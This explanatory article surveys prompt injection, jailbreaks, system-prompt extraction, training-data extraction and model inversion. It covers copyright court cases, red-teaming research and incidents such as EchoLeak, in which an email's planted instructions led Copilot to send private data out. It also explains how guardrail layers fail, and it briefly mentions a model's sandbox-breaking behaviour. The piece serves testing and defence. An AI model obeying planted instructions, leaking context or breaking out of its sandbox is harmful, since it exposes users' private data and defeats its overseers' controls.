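# Prompt injection and model inversion as tests for training-data leaks and guardrail bypass in language models

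## What the tests look for, and who needs the answer

Prompt injection and model inversion are two families of attack on machine-learning systems. Researchers, security testers and, lately, parties to lawsuits use such attacks to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They want to find out whether a model will reproduce its training text and whether someone can bypass the measures meant to stop harmful or private output.

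Whether a model has memorised private text and whether its guardrails can be bypassed are separate questions. A model can hold a private letter word for word but never reveal it because a filter removes it from every reply, while another model may have weak safety measures and nothing private to leak. The questions are related in practice because some of the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous advice also stop it from reciting a novel, so a tester who bypasses them may also find memorised text.

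### From training text to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California on whether Meta could lawfully train its models on copyrighted books, describes the procedure. Developers remove a word from a piece of text, have the model predict it, adjust the model according to whether it was right, and repeat this billions or trillions of times. The adjustments change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network passes a signal to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, so an ordinary conversation with a chatbot does not change them.

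The weights contain no folder of documents. Whatever the model retains of its training text, it retains as a pattern spread over a great many numbers. For most text that pattern is too faint to bring the original back. For some it is strong enough, and the model has then memorised the text. A German judgment on song lyrics, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), gives a typical cause: the same words stood on many websites, so the model met them over and over in training. (LG München I is the Munich Regional Court I.)

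A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues the text it receives. Developers therefore train it further on selected prompts paired with ideal answers, and on people's comparisons of several answers to the same prompt. This alignment training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, and it produces an aligned model. A learned refusal is one kind of guardrail. Other guardrails are separate programs that screen the user's request or the model's reply. A production model is one that the public can use, with its guardrails in place.

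A model has two sources of text: its weights and its context window, which is everything it receives for a single reply. The context window includes the user's messages, any documents or web pages the system has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions from the developer. A chatbot that recites a newspaper article may have memorised it in training or just fetched it, and the reply looks the same either way. The lawyers who gathered the evidence in the Munich case therefore made sure that the chatbot ran no web search.

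A language model generates its reply one token at a time. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities, then the system picks one token and repeats the process with that token added to the input. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks a token other than the most likely one, so the same prompt can produce a leak on one run and nothing on the next. Some programming interfaces supply the probabilities, and a tester who can see them learns much more than one with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read the replies.

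### Three meanings of "model inversion"

In its strict sense, model inversion means computing a hidden input or training record from a model's outputs or internal numbers. For example, someone might work out an undisclosed entry in a patient's file from a medical model's predictions about that patient. The search systems that feed documents to chatbots store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a tester with a copy of the embeddings can try to reconstruct the passages. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes free security standards, recommends this test for any system that stores embeddings.

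Some researchers also use "inversion" for attacks that recover a hidden prompt. A company may have spent months writing its chatbot's system prompt, and a competitor may try to reconstruct it from the replies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call these attacks prompt stealing and prompt reconstruction. The prompt is in the context window, so recovering it gives a tester no information about the training data.

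Security checklists often use "model inversion" in a third, looser sense, to mean getting a model to recite memorised training text. The research literature calls this training-data extraction. The tester supplies a prompt and compares the reply with a known text, which requires no backward calculation.

Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by direction in their survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. Model inversion, extraction and membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data) are listed as three separate attacks that run from the model to the data. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its guardrails should block, run from data to model. Others classify attacks differently. OWASP counts the disclosure of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection, so a security auditor and a researcher could classify the same leaked phone number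 differently. Zhao and colleagues treat training-data extraction as a branch of model extraction, a term that otherwise means copying the model itself, and they include under it some attacks that compute text from a model's internal activations, which are inversion by the strict definition.

From here on, we use "model inversion" only in its strict sense. This includes attacks that compute a hidden prompt from a model's outputs, and we state when the target is a prompt. When a model reproduces memorised text word for word, or nearly so, we call it "extraction".

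| Attack | What the tester obtains | Where it comes from | Access needed | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Obedience to planted text; often private material from the conversation or from fetched documents | Context window | Black-box; for the indirect kind, a way to place text where the system will read it | The planted instruction takes effect: a marker appears in the reply, or a tool performs the action |
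| Jailbreak | Output that a guardrail should block | Mostly weights | Black-box | A person or a grading model finds that the reply breaks a written rule |
| Extraction | Training text, word for word or nearly so | Weights | Black-box is enough; probabilities help | A match with the known original, too long for chance, with no web search running |
| Membership inference | A yes or no: was this record in the training data? | Weights | Usually probabilities | Known members and known non-members come out apart more often than guessing would achieve |
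| Model inversion | A hidden attribute, input or passage | Weights, embeddings or other internal numbers | Probabilities or internals, as a rule | The reconstruction is closer to the truth than a guess made without the model |
| Recovery of a hidden prompt | The system prompt or something equivalent | Context window | Black-box | Close similarity to the real prompt, or the same behaviour on test inputs |

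The attacks in the table can also be combined. One way to extract training data is to generate a lot of text and then use membership inference to pick out the passages the model has memorised. Wang and Luan credit earlier work with showing that extraction can reduce to membership inference in this way. A jailbreak can likewise be the first step of an extraction.

Of these attacks, extraction has a definition short enough to write out. For a model $M$ with training data $D_{train}$, and a tester who has a set of prompts $P$, Zhao and colleagues define the extracted data as

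$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{train} : \exists\, p \in P \text{ such that } \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \,\}$$

A training item $d$ counts as extracted if at least one prompt $p$ in the set draws a reply whose similarity to $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Most disputes over results are about some part of this definition. A tester who uses more prompts or a lower threshold will find more leaks in the same model. To apply the definition, the tester must also know what is in $D_{train}$, which outsiders seldom do. Much of the research is about how to establish a leak without that knowledge. The courts in Munich and California had an easier task because it was already clear in both cases that the developer had collected the works for training.

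### Why testers attack instead of asking

The obvious way to learn whether a model has memorised a book is to ask it for the book. Sometimes that works. In the Munich case, brought by the German music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, the society's lawyers asked ChatGPT in plain German for the words of nine well-known songs, then for the chorus and the verses. The replies were altered versions of the lyrics, yet close enough that the court ruled out coincidence. (In part of the tests the lawyers used customised chatbots, whose instructions described them as experts able to give any lyrics correctly and in full. That is a nudge, though a mild one.)

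A refusal is much harder to interpret. If the model declines or offers a summary, the text may never have been in the training data, the model may not have retained enough of it to reproduce it, the model may have learned not to recite it, or a filter may have removed it from the reply. An ordinary question cannot distinguish between these explanations. Developers also train models not to recite text. Meta did so with its Llama models, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the measures appeared to work. This training changes a model's output, which is a poor guide to what its weights hold. By attacking some aligned models, researchers have extracted far more training text than ordinary use would suggest was there.

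Testing guardrails presents the same difficulty. A chatbot that refuses a thousand blunt requests for something forbidden may still answer one worded to get past the refusal. Guardrails are meant to stop people who try to get around them, so a fair test has to include such attempts.

Much of OWASP's procedure is meant to keep testers from wrongly concluding that a system is safe. Testers should collect known attacks and adapt them to the system, so a test of a car dealer's chatbot would include attempts to make it quote a price. Each attack should have its own detector, such as a search pattern for the secret the tester hopes to expose. Testers should also vary the wording, because a filter may recognise one phrasing and miss another. For systems that carry out tasks over many steps, OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because resistance to one does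 not predict resistance to the other.

It also requires repeated runs, reported as rates instead of the pass or fail of a conventional security test. If a prompt draws out a secret with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. A service with millions of users will produce a leak with a 1% rate every day, but a tester who tries once will miss it 99 times in 100. The chance of missing it is still about 37% after 100 attempts and falls to 5% only after roughly 300.

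OWASP advises testers to send their attacks through the whole system, with the same filters, settings and permissions as in production. That is the right way to find out whether the product is safe to offer, but a clean result doesn't rule out that the weights contain a text, because the output filter may have blocked it. A thorough examination would test the model both with and without the filters and report the results separately.

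Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, which show that the model contains the training text or that its guardrail can be bypassed. When attacks fail, testers learn only that those attacks did not work in that number of attempts, and future attacks may be better.

### Who acts on the results

Developers need the answer first, while they can still retrain a model or add a filter. OWASP tells them to test at least before deployment and regularly afterwards. By its standard, a system fails if the harm is more than its owner can accept, given how likely the attack is. It also says testers should assume that attackers already know every attack in the set. A leak that sets off an alarm may be tolerable if someone responds fast enough.

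Two other reference works supply common terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques against AI systems, with separate entries for prompt injection, jailbreaks and model inversion. Testers can use both to specify which attack they ran, but neither sets a leak rate below which a model passes.

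Privacy regulators need to know whether a model itself counts as personal data, because European data-protection law applies to a model from which people's details can be extracted but not to an anonymous one. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, declined to treat models trained on personal data as anonymous by default. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries even by accident, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists resistance to membership inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training data among the things that an authority may examine. Attack results are therefore close to indispensable as evidence, because a model's answers to ordinary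 questions don't show what an attacker could extract.

Extraction tests have so far helped different sides in different court cases, and the outcomes differ sharply. In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the use of their books to train Llama, and Meta won. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data and could get no more than 50 tokens, a sentence or two, from any of the books. The plaintiffs' expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to recitation, and testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lack of meaningful output counted against the claim that Llama could substitute for the books in the market, and the judge held the training to be fair use, the American exception that permits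 some copying without permission. The tests measured what Llama produced after Meta had trained it not to recite, which was the right measurement for a question about lost sales but does not show how much of the books the weights hold.

The authors cannot appeal yet. *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (Weld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge decided to hold back the fair-use question until it could be appealed together with other cases. The remaining dispute before the trial court is whether Meta passed pirated books on to other BitTorrent users while downloading them, and extraction tests have no bearing on that.

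Extraction evidence won the case in Munich. In November 2025, LG München I held that song lyrics were fixed in the weights of OpenAI's models 4 and 4o, and that this alone was an act of copying, even though nobody could identify the particular numbers that held a song. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also stores music in a changed and compressed form. The court held that the copy inside the model exists even if revealing it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. But the difficulty of getting the lyrics out can matter a great deal when deciding who is responsible for a copy in the model's reply. OpenAI was responsible because the prompts were simple, but responsibility may pass to a user who provokes the output. A leak obtained by an elaborate jailbreak could therefore still support a claim about the copy in the weights, but it might defeat a claim about the copy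 in the reply.

OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026), the company argues that the judgment misunderstands the technology because its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone could simply retrieve. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court.

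The same Munich court applied the same reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times per song, giving the lyrics, the title and a style but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno objected that such narrow prompts had caused the resemblance. The court disagreed and held that repetition by itself does not steer a model. That seems right, but a match found once in 176 attempts is weaker evidence than a match found every time, so a result should include the number of attempts. The court also rejected a defence based on American fair use, largely because Suno's model, unlike those in the well-known US cases, produced recognisable copies. The judgment is not final.

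In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest of the American cases by money, the court held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not (Sher Tremonte, *A $1.5 Billion Warning*, 2026). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Two law firms have since appealed, but only over their exclusion from the lawyers' fees (Berg, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, 2026). The settlement does not release claims over the output of Anthropic's models (National Law Review, *AI vs. Authors Update*, 2026). This is the important term for testers, because an author who could show that a model reproduces a book could still sue.

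The EU's highest court is considering a related case in which the text came through the context window. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, objects to answers that Google's Gemini produced from its press articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, according to Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. He thinks a chatbot may still infringe the publisher's rights when it fetches an article and recognisably reuses its wording, but that EU law freely permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining. The Munich court has refused to apply that exception to memorised works. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule in the coming months.

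## How prompt injection works and what it can expose

Prompt injection works through the context window, without changing the model's weights or requiring access to them. The attacker only needs to put text where the model will receive it, either by typing a message or by leaving it in a document that the system will later fetch.

### One sequence of tokens

An application built on a language model assembles the model's input from several sources. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrivAgent*, give the example of a medical tool. Its developer has written an instruction to list the current medications in the record that follows. The application adds the patient's record, and the model receives the two as one piece of text. A chatbot's context window holds more, but the software fills it in the same way. If the joined sequence is $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the model computes

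$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

for every possible next token. Nothing in this expression records who wrote which token.

Developers try to mark who wrote each part of the input by having software wrap it in role tags, special tokens that label it as system prompt, user message, tool output (such as a fetched web page) or the model's own earlier text. Training then teaches the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, so they can't enforce these rules the way an operating system can deny a program access to a file regardless of what the program does. They only shift the probabilities of the next tokens, by an amount that depends on training.

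An assistant that screens job applications has a system prompt asking for a three-sentence summary of each CV and a score from 1 to 10. A recruiter uploads a CV and asks for the summary. Between education and work experience, the applicant has written that anyone summarising the document should end with the word "marmalade". The software joins the system prompt, the recruiter's request and the CV, adds the tags and passes the result to the model. The sequence now contains two requests about the form of the summary, one from the developer and one from the applicant, and a single reply can satisfy both. The training data is full of text in which people do what the preceding lines ask, so a summary that ends in "marmalade" is a likely continuation. The recruiter will see the stray word unless the tags and the training about rank outweigh that tendency.

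Getting a model to output a stray word is a good test of prompt injection because the word is harmless and easy to search for. A job applicant could use the same mechanism to ask for a score of 10, and the recruiter would see nothing odd. Some applicants have tried this by hiding instructions in white type on a white page.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags count inside four open models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to real conversations in which they had put the users' messages inside tool-output tags. On average, the probe still gave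 those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Text that sounds like a user's request produces nearly the same internal pattern as text inside user tags. The further into a long system prompt a passage appeared, the less it registered as system text.

Ye and colleagues then checked whether the trace predicts successful attacks. An AI agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same over 1,000 attempts, while the wording around it came from 212 templates. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and in 70% where it gave the highest. This is a correlation, and wording that sounds like a user might work for some other reason. However, the pattern also held among templates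 that all claimed to come from the user, which makes that explanation less likely. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep roles apart better.

Standard injections now often fail. In a separate test on agents, one model obeyed a standard injection in 26% of attempts and the others in 0–2%. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to 56–70%. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track who wrote what. If they are right, a model can resist every known attack in a test set and still be vulnerable to new ones.

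### Where the name and the indirect form came from

The attack became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, when given a sentence to translate into French, would follow an instruction inside the sentence instead. It did so even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published a day later, the software developer Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Willison also found that the attack could make GPT-3 print its prompt. Twitter users soon did this to a recruitment company's bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work. The bot disclosed that it had been instructed to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

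According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also places a private report in May, before Goodside's public demonstration in September. Willison (2025) credits the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on May 13, 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack".

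In all these cases the attacker typed the text into the system, which is called direct injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker need not use the system at all. Once a chatbot fetches web pages or reads email, anyone who can publish a page or send an email can put text into other people's context windows. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open, and it followed instructions on the page even if the user couldn't see them. The demonstrations did not include success rates. In these attacks an outsider works against the user, who may only have asked for a summary, whereas in direct injection the user works against the developer.

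### Injection and jailbreak

Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people distinguish the two differently. Willison (2024) objected that many use "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else. A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety measures built into the model itself.

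Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar, a vendor, reads MITRE's ATLAS the same way, although ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a higher-ranking role, such as the system prompt.

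The choice of definition affects what a test will catch. A model that writes "marmalade" at the end of a summary has broken no safety rule, so a jailbreak test would not record it. Someone who talks a model with no developer instructions into giving dangerous advice has jailbroken it without injecting anything in Willison's sense. If a web page causes a chatbot to give the same advice, that is both an injection and a jailbreak. A security team shouldn't expect a filter trained on requests for dangerous advice to stop the applicant with the doctored CV.

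### What a successful injection exposes

An injection can expose anything in the context window and use any tool the application has connected to the model.

Most experiments target the system prompt, because a tester can plant a known one and compare it with the model's output. Nie and colleagues took system prompts from a public collection, used 88 to train an attacking model by trial and error, and kept 58 for testing. They installed each test prompt in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and attacked them. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that needed fewer word changes to match the planted prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.53 on Claude 3 Haiku to 0.81 on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Hand-written attacks from earlier work averaged between 0.31 and 0.71. Each score is the best of ten tries, so a single attempt would usually recover less.

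They also attacked 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and counted all 12 as successes. Nobody outside the companies knew the real system prompts, so people had to judge whether the output looked genuine, which is weaker evidence than a match with a known text. A filter placed in front of the applications stopped every hand-written attack but none of the trained ones.

*PrivAgent* dates from December 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones it targeted. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were current in January 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The attacker is an AI agent that chooses each approach based on the results of earlier ones. With no protection, the text it recovered had an average similarity of 0.72 to the planted prompt. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this to 0.68, and adding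 a detailed description of known attacks lowered it to 0.59.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that even the best of these defences leaks substantial information. That may be right, but it is hard to tell because they compared embeddings, which reflect meaning rather than exact wording. Nie and colleagues had rejected embeddings for this purpose because a reply that follows the system prompt without revealing it also scores high. Interpreting the 0.59 score would require comparing it with the score of a reply from the same model that doesn't reveal the prompt.

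Long system prompts are harder to recover. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, assembled 150 of them, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An established attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also recovered less when the application showed only the final answer and hid the model's intermediate work, as many agents do. (Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack, so the difficulty is relative.)

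They also show that counting shared words can be badly misleading, because a supposed leak can score high even when it reverses the real instruction. In their example, the real instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar and summarise the coming events. A version in which the agent must refuse to do so scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, while a version that keeps the meaning but changes the words and layout scores 27.

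For most organisations, the documents a system fetches are worth more than its system prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats and adding the results to the model's context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. The email contained instructions worded as if for its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search could fetch the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive material from its context into a web address, which the employee's software contacted automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the attacker never had access to Copilot.

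According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, so EchoLeak is a demonstration against a live product rather than a known theft.

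Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection turned into concrete data theft from a production system. Willison (2025) instead described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim did not have to click a link or point the chatbot at the attacker's document.

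If a model can use tools, an injection can also make it take actions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes several cases from a report by the Center for Internet Security. In one demonstration, a coding assistant processed a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent pieces of code and a cloud-service key to an outside address. In another, called GeminiJack, instructions in shared documents or calendar entries caused Google's enterprise search to send out company data. Morris II was an experimental worm that spread by email. An assistant stored a malicious message in its database, later retrieved it, and wrote new emails that contained the same instructions and private information. An injection stored this way can affect conversations long after the one in which it arrived.

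### Why this is not yet a leak of training data

Everything exposed in these cases was in the context window, or accessible through a connected tool, when the model produced its reply. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could have revealed the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. None of this had to be in the training data of GPT-4, the model behind Copilot. The attack would have worked just as well on a memo written that morning. Deleting the memo would have prevented the leak, but retraining the model without it would not.

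Nie and colleagues also tried their method on the training data of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public and searchable, with much less success than on system prompts. In up to 20,000 queries, 5.9% of the outputs matched something in that text, compared with 0.04% and 0.1% for two hand-written attacks from earlier work. All the attacks together recovered a tiny fraction of the training text. The comparison with system prompts is rough, because those results were similarity scores on a different scale and the search of OLMo's data accepted partial matches. Training data is harder to extract because it is enormous and the model has memorised only a small part of it, while a system prompt is one short text present in every request.

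The two kinds of leak can occur in one reply. For example, a model might follow a planted instruction to recite a novel it memorized in training. A tester then has to establish separately that the instruction came through the context and that the novel came from the weights.

### Tracing a leak to the context or the weights

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains a stranger's phone number. The developer can first save the complete input for that reply, including the system prompt, fetched documents and any stored memories, and search it for the number. If the number is there, the input is enough to explain the leak, although the weights may also hold the number. An outside tester can't see the whole input and has to experiment.

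The basic test of whether a leaked number came from the model's context or its training data is to repeat the request without the suspected source. The tester starts a new conversation with the same model version and settings, but without web search, stored memories or any documents that might contain the number. The tester keeps the injected instruction that drew out the number, because removing it along with the documents could stop the model from producing a number it has memorised. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the number came from the context.

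Because replies vary, both versions need many runs. If the number appears in 40 of 50 runs with the documents and in none of 50 without them, the documents account for nearly all of the leak. A true rate of 6% without the documents would still produce no hits in 50 runs about 1 time in 20, but a rate of 80% could not. If the number appears about as often without the documents, it came from the weights, from a part of the context the tester missed, or from a lucky guess.

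A planted marker gives clearer evidence of where the reply's text comes from. The tester puts a new random string next to the phone number in the document and repeats the request. The string is too new to be in the training data, and a model has about one chance in $10^{31}$ of guessing 20 random letters and digits. If the string appears in the reply, text from that document can reach the reply. The phone number could still have come from elsewhere, so the tester should also change one of its digits in the document. If the reply contains the new digit, the number came from the context. If it contains the old one, the number came from the weights or from another copy in the context.

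| What the tester changes | Result if the context is the source | Result if the weights are the source |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the document but keeps the request | The text disappears or becomes rare | The text appears about as often as before |
| Adds a random marker beside the text | The marker can appear in the reply | The text appears without the marker |
| Alters one detail in the document | The reply has the altered detail | The reply has the original detail |

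Real results can be mixed, since a famous article may be in the context and the weights at once.

The marker has to be something the model could not produce otherwise. Willison describes a test from March 2024 in which researchers took the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, hid a question in it about which river runs through London, and searched the output for the answer. "Thames" in the output is good evidence that the model answered the hidden question, because nothing else in the text would lead to it. It is not evidence that information leaked from the context, because the model already knew the answer from training.

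Agreement between repeated replies is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Besides their controlled test, Zheng and colleagues attacked 41 commercial models whose system prompts they did not know. They counted an extraction as successful when repeated and differently worded attacks produced similar descriptions, and all 41 models met that standard. But 68% of the recovered "prompts" contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, and 11 of the models named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to name a rival as the model's maker in its own system prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistake to training on other models' output. If they are right, those answers came from the models' weights and would be consistent across attacks without appearing in a system prompt.

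They acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy. In tests with a known system prompt, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, and for Grok, whose prompt is public, the recovered text had a similarity of 0.89 to the real one. Those models certainly had a prompt to find, but a model accessed through an API may not have one and can still fluently describe one.

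## How guardrail bypass is tested and scored

A company that offers a chatbot usually uses several guardrails. It trains the model to refuse some requests, screens inputs and outputs, and limits what the model can do with its tools. An attack that gets past one guardrail may do no harm if another catches the result, so a success rate means little unless we know which guardrails were active during the test.

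### The layers and how each one fails

Refusal training fails when a model answers a request that its developer trained it to decline. The failure can be partial, as when the model apologizes and then gives the forbidden answer, or agrees to the request but produces nothing useful.

An input filter, often a smaller language model, fails when it passes a request that breaks the rules, usually because the wording is unlike the examples it was trained on. This failure can go unnoticed because the main model may still refuse. An output filter fails when forbidden text reaches the user. Developers now combine several kinds of filter. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, those around Google's model of that name include language models that classify text, probes that read the model's internal activations, checks for fixed text patterns, and monitors that read the model's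 written reasoning.

A model that can use tools can cause harm through its actions as well as its text. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user asking Gemini why last month's electric bill was so high. One of the emails Gemini reads is a fake promotion with a hidden instruction to send private details to an outside link. Classifiers scan the email before it reaches the part of the system that plans the task, and further checks in the model look for signs of injection. If both miss it, fixed rules outside the model still restrict which web addresses Gemini can contact. A separate agent reviews each proposed action and should ask the user to confirm high-impact ones.

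Google's reason for the address rules is that no detector catches every injection. Such a rule has the same effect however persuasive the email is. It can still fail, for example if the attacker can read one of the permitted addresses.

A tester who attacks only through the chat window may never find out whether such a rule works, because the model may decline to try the forbidden action. OWASP therefore recommends sending forbidden commands directly to the permission check. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the system prompt fails this test because nothing enforces it once an injection has taken effect. OWASP also tells testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or it was already broken.

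According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead. A tester who looks only at the reply could miss the block and credit Fable with the older model's answer, so testers have to log which model replied.

The combined failure rate of several guardrail layers has to be measured by testing the whole system. If 10% of attacks get past the input filter and 5% get past the refusal training, the combined rate is 0.5% only if the two layers fail independently. But a request disguised well enough to get past the filter is more likely than most to get past the refusal training too.

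### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed list of forbidden requests, some plain and some disguised. Anyone can run the same list on any model, so scores are comparable as long as the list and the scoring stay the same. But lists often change because they become less informative as newer models handle more of the requests safely. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported removing items from StrongReject, a public set of forbidden requests, when all its models back to GPT-4o handled them safely. This makes the test more informative, but it also changes the score of a model that hasn't changed. For example, if a model fails 10 of 1,000 requests, removing 800 that it handles safely raises its failure rate from 1% to 5%.

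Human red teams are good at inventing attacks that no existing list contains. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs continuing public contests with a community of more than 23,000 testers and turns their findings into benchmarks. A team's success rate depends on its members' skill, pay and patience, so rates from different teams are hard to compare.

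In an automated search, a program writes attacks and uses the replies to write new ones. The attacking model that Nie and colleagues trained to recover system prompts works this way, as does OpenAI's GPT-Red. A search can make far more attempts than a human team, though most of them may be variations on one idea. Random variation is a simpler method in which a program repeatedly sends the same request with small random changes, without using the replies to guide them.

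Tests that plant instructions in documents need an extra check. If a chatbot doesn't obey an instruction planted in a company's file store, the model may have read it and not followed it, or the search may never have fetched the file. OWASP tells testers to put the document through the real upload process and confirm that the search returns it before they examine what the model does. They should also plant some instructions in files that match the user's question poorly, since search systems sometimes fetch those too.

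All of these can run as single messages or as conversations, and success rates can differ greatly between the two. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, an outside company, tested GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Many testers instead report the share of goals that an attack reached at least once, where a goal is one forbidden thing the tester tries to obtain. The two figures can differ widely. If a tester tries ten goals 100 times each and succeeds once on each of five goals, the rate is 0.5% per attempt and 50% per goal.

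An average success rate across attack strategies can hide how well the best one works, which is what an attacker would care about most. In *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, Unit 42, a security company's team, attacked 17 chatbot applications by hand in late 2024. For each goal, it used six single-message strategies, with five prompts per strategy and five tries per prompt, for a total of 2,550 attempts across the applications. Attempts to obtain malicious software succeeded 28.3% of the time with single messages and 54.6% with two multi-turn strategies. Unit 42 concluded that multi-turn attacks are generally more effective for this goal, but warns that the comparison was uneven because it had picked the two strongest multi-turn strategies. The best single-message strategy, which wrapped the request in a story, succeeded in 73.9% of attempts, well above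 either multi-turn strategy. The single-message average was low because it included strategies that had stopped working.

The same test produced a rate of 0.4% for leaks of training data, which Unit 42 took as a sign of robust protection. All the successes came from one strategy against one application, where about ten of the 25 tries succeeded, or 40%. The overall rate was reassuring for the other 16 applications but obscured a serious problem in this one.

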